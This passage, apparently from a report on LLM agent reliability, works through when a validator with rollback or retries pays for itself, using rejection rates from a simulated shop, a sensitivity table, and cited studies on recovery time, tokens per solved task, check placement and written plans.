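- *r*, the share of rejected wrong outputs that the new attempt repairs
- *s*, the share of rejected correct outputs that the new attempt spoils
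- *L*, the loss from releasing a wrong output
- *U*, the cost of undoing and redoing an output
- *c*, the cost of checking one output

Suppose the worker gets one new attempt after a rejection, and the system releases whatever it produces. Repairs then remove a share *edr* of wrong releases, and spoiled work adds (1 − *e*)*fs*. The system has to undo every rejected output, which is a share *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f* of the total. The arrangement pays for itself if

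*L* × [*edr* − (1 − *e*)*fs*] > *U* × [*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*] + *c*

The simulated shop of Zhang and colleagues supplies some of the numbers. Its validator correctly rejected 36% of all runs and wrongly rejected 7%. It had no way to send work back, so the other two rates here are assumptions: the new attempt repairs half of the wrong outputs and spoils a fifth of the correct ones. Wrong releases then fall by

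0.36 × 0.5 − 0.07 × 0.2 ≈ 0.17

or about 17 percentage points, from 60% to 43%. The system also has to undo 43% of runs. A wrong release must therefore cost about 2.6 times as much as an undo (0.43 / 0.17), before any checking costs.

In the earlier example, a wrong hotel date loses $400 and canceling costs $150, so the ratio is just under 2.7. The average gain is about $67 per run and the average cost of undoing is about $65, which leaves $2 for the check. If the validator checks the draft before the agent books, undoing only means drafting again, and nearly all of the $67 remains.

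The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it describes.

| Case | Fall in wrong releases | Runs undone | Minimum cost of a wrong release, in undos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's rates with the assumptions above | 16.7 points | 43% | 2.6 |
| New attempt repairs 80% | 27.6 points | 43% | 1.6 |
| New attempt repairs 16%, as in Dubey's plain retry | 4.4 points | 43% | 9.8 |
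| Validator never rejects correct work | 18.1 points | 36% | 2.0 |
| Workers are right 90% of the time | −0.1 points | 22% | No cost is high enough |

In the last case, the new attempts spoil more correct outputs than the few wrong ones they repair. With these rates for the validator and the new attempt, rollback reduces wrong releases only when more than about 10% of outputs are wrong. A team that upgrades its workers but keeps the old validator could therefore make a useful rollback slightly harmful.

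There is also reason to doubt that half of the shop's wrong outputs could be repaired. Zhang and colleagues separately tested a configuration that evaluated the work and tried to repair it. It produced correct results in 36.2% of runs, against 37.9% for agents without extra support, and cost about twice as much. These results don't give a repair rate, because the two groups did not cover exactly the same runs and the evaluator was not the validator in the calculation, but they make 50% look optimistic for those models.

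A system can instead keep retrying until the validator approves. If each attempt has a probability *a* of approval and attempts are independent, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected number of attempts as 1/*a*. At the shop's approval rate of 57%, that is 1.76 attempts per run, or 0.76 undos. If every attempt were as good as the first, 42% of the released results would be wrong, about 18 percentage points fewer than without the check and barely better than with the single repair attempt above. Retrying would be justified only if a wrong release were more than four times as bad as an undo.

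### Which costs matter

The validator's model calls are often a small part of the expense. In the shop, the check added less than one cent per run, so it would pay for itself if a wrong release did about two cents' worth of damage. But this estimate leaves out the correct results that the validator withheld and the cost of reversing the agent's earlier actions.

Restoring files can also add little to recovery time. In tests of *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, rollback took 2.9% of the recovery time. Most of the rest was spent running the step that failed and checking that the agent could resume. In a separate test of 45 risky workflows, the average task time fell from 25.6 to 23.6 seconds when the system rejected dangerous actions. These rejections ended runs early, so the drop does not mean that tasks were completed faster.

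Tokens used per solved task is a fairer measure. *Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026) reports this for a system that checks whether an agent is ready for its next step and goes back if it is not. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the system used more tokens per attempt on every benchmark. Per solved task, it used fewer tokens on the harder sets of AppWorld tasks, about the same number on simple household tasks, and more on science tasks, even though it solved many more of those.

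Placing the checks well can lower the total. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models checks as most useful where errors are most likely, which would be late in a long run by a single agent or at the end of each worker's part in a divided task. The argument assumes that a validator with a fresh context shares fewer of the worker's errors, which the paper leaves untested. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) adds that a check on incoming material can stop only inherited errors. If the hotel agent receives the right arrival date but often misreads it, even a perfect check of the flight agent's handoff will do little good.

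Preventing errors can be cheaper than undoing them. In another experiment in the shop, Zhang and colleagues gave agents either a written plan for the specific task or the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. The plans raised the share of correct results by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. In the main experiment, runs with written plans cost no more than runs without them. But someone had to write each plan by hand, and the records do not show how much the writer knew about the solution.
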